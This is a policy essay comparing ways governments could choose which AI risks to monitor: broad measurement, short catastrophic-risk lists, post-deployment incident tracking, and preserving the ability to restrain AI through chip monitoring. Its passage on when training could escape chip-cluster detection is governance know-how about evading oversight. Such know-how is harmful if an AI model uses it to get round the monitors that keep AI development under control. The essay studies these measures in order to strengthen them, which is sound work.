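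The survey's probability estimates are less reliable than its comparisons. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The survey also counts both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as a "catastrophe", so a 20% chance of one covers very different events. The comparisons are weak at the top of the ranking, where first and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Only 12 participants said they worked for a government, so the panel had little first-hand knowledge of what an agency can do.

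### Four rules for choosing what to monitor

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI broadly and continuously, following research papers, benchmark scores, the computing power behind new models, how each industry uses AI, and the harm it causes. The strongest argument for this approach is that it can catch what nobody thought to list, as happened with code-breaking.

"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" predicted in 2021 that governments without a system for monitoring AI would be surprised and respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Something close to this happened in June 2026, when, according to Lawfare, the White House set up a voluntary process for sharing models and then blocked access to some within two weeks.

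Their version, however, would have limited governments to roughly what an ordinary customer could see. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to ordinary customers, so a broad system now needs access to unreleased models.

The main drawback of measuring everything is that staff may produce reports nobody uses. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw this and suggested starting with small projects that meet a department's clear need. That is sensible, but departments mostly ask about problems they are already responsible for, so this approach could bring back the bias that broad measurement is supposed to correct.

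A short list of catastrophic risks makes better use of scarce specialists. Few people can judge whether a model's virology advice would work, and if a government asks them to assess fifty subjects, their answers will be shallow. A short list also lets companies know what to prepare for. But such a list tends to stay short and to reflect the agencies that wrote it. Like OpenAI's framework, it may also define catastrophe too narrowly to include a stolen election.

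Another approach is to track what people do with AI after its release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that tests before release can't fully predict harm, because harm depends on how people use a model and which other tools they connect to it. The paper recommends that governments collect data on which industries use AI and for what, and link it to incident reports. American drug regulators similarly monitor the population for side effects and add warnings or withdraw a product.

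This approach is most useful for political manipulation, where laboratory scores are a poor guide to effects on an election and much of the best evidence comes from reports that companies publish voluntarily. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a firmer system for security, in which companies would decide in advance what counts as an incident and report incidents promptly, and a government agency would contain them and then strengthen defences.

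The main drawback of monitoring how people use AI is the loss of privacy. A government that read everyone's chatbot conversations to find a few propagandists would be carrying out mass document analysis on its own citizens, with the false alarms that involves. Stein and colleagues suggest using anonymised data or logs that users choose to donate, but a careful propagandist won't donate any and can run an open model privately. Reports after the fact also come too late for an engineered epidemic.

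*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks instead which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later if they decided they had to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, assumes that restraint would mean limiting the computing power used to train models and keeping large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. Training is the place to intervene because it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

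The paper lists 15 ways to lose control and rates how reversible each is. Five are almost impossible to undo, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods. Six are difficult to undo, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other four, including AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible.

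Nobody can say how long monitors will be able to detect the training of dangerous models by finding large groups of chips, because published estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. They put the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of ability at anywhere from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and monitors can't find groups smaller than 100, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before training can escape detection. That would take about 6.3 years at the slow rate (log 1,000 ÷ log 3) and about 1.7 years at the fast rate (log 1,000 ÷ log 60).

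Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early instead of waiting for a clear signal. Tracking chips, requiring companies to report new capabilities and protecting whistleblowers would be a fairly small burden now. The burden would be much larger if governments used the powers they had preserved, because they would have to restrict some research, and perhaps interview scientists and let rivals inspect military sites. It is also unclear from the argument how much preparation is enough, since a deadline no one can see could always be tomorrow. Still, tracking chips and requiring reports would be useful even to a government that never wants to halt anything.

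Governments can combine these rules. They could use a cheap, broad survey to choose subjects for a short list, and correct both using reports from actual use. They would still have to decide which capability the next team of testers should examine.

### Ranking by what early notice would prevent

Standard risk management multiplies the chance of a harm by its size. For monitoring, a third factor matters, because noticing a danger early is worth little if nobody can do anything about it:

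priority = chance of serious harm × size of harm × share of it that early notice would prevent

The numbers in this example are invented, with size on a scale where 10 is very bad.

| Invented harm | Chance | Size | Share prevented | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

B is the less likely harm, but it deserves attention first because early notice would prevent an estimated four times as large a share of it as of A. On likelihood and size alone, A would rank first, by 5 to 2. A would also rank first if early notice prevented less than half of B. If monitoring B costs twice as much as monitoring A, each pound spent on A prevents more harm.

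The Delphi study covered chance and size but not the third factor, though comparing its two scenarios gives a rough indication of it. Experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and the AI race, and by nine for weapons and cyberattacks. The race ties for first on that measure, although it ranked fourth of the five by chance of catastrophe. But pragmatic efforts include far more than early notice, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

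The third factor also depends on who receives the warning. If an intelligence agency learns that AI can now reliably search a whole country's messages, the warning may prevent no abuse, because the agency is the likely user. The same finding could prevent a good deal of abuse if it went to a court or legislature with the power to set limits.
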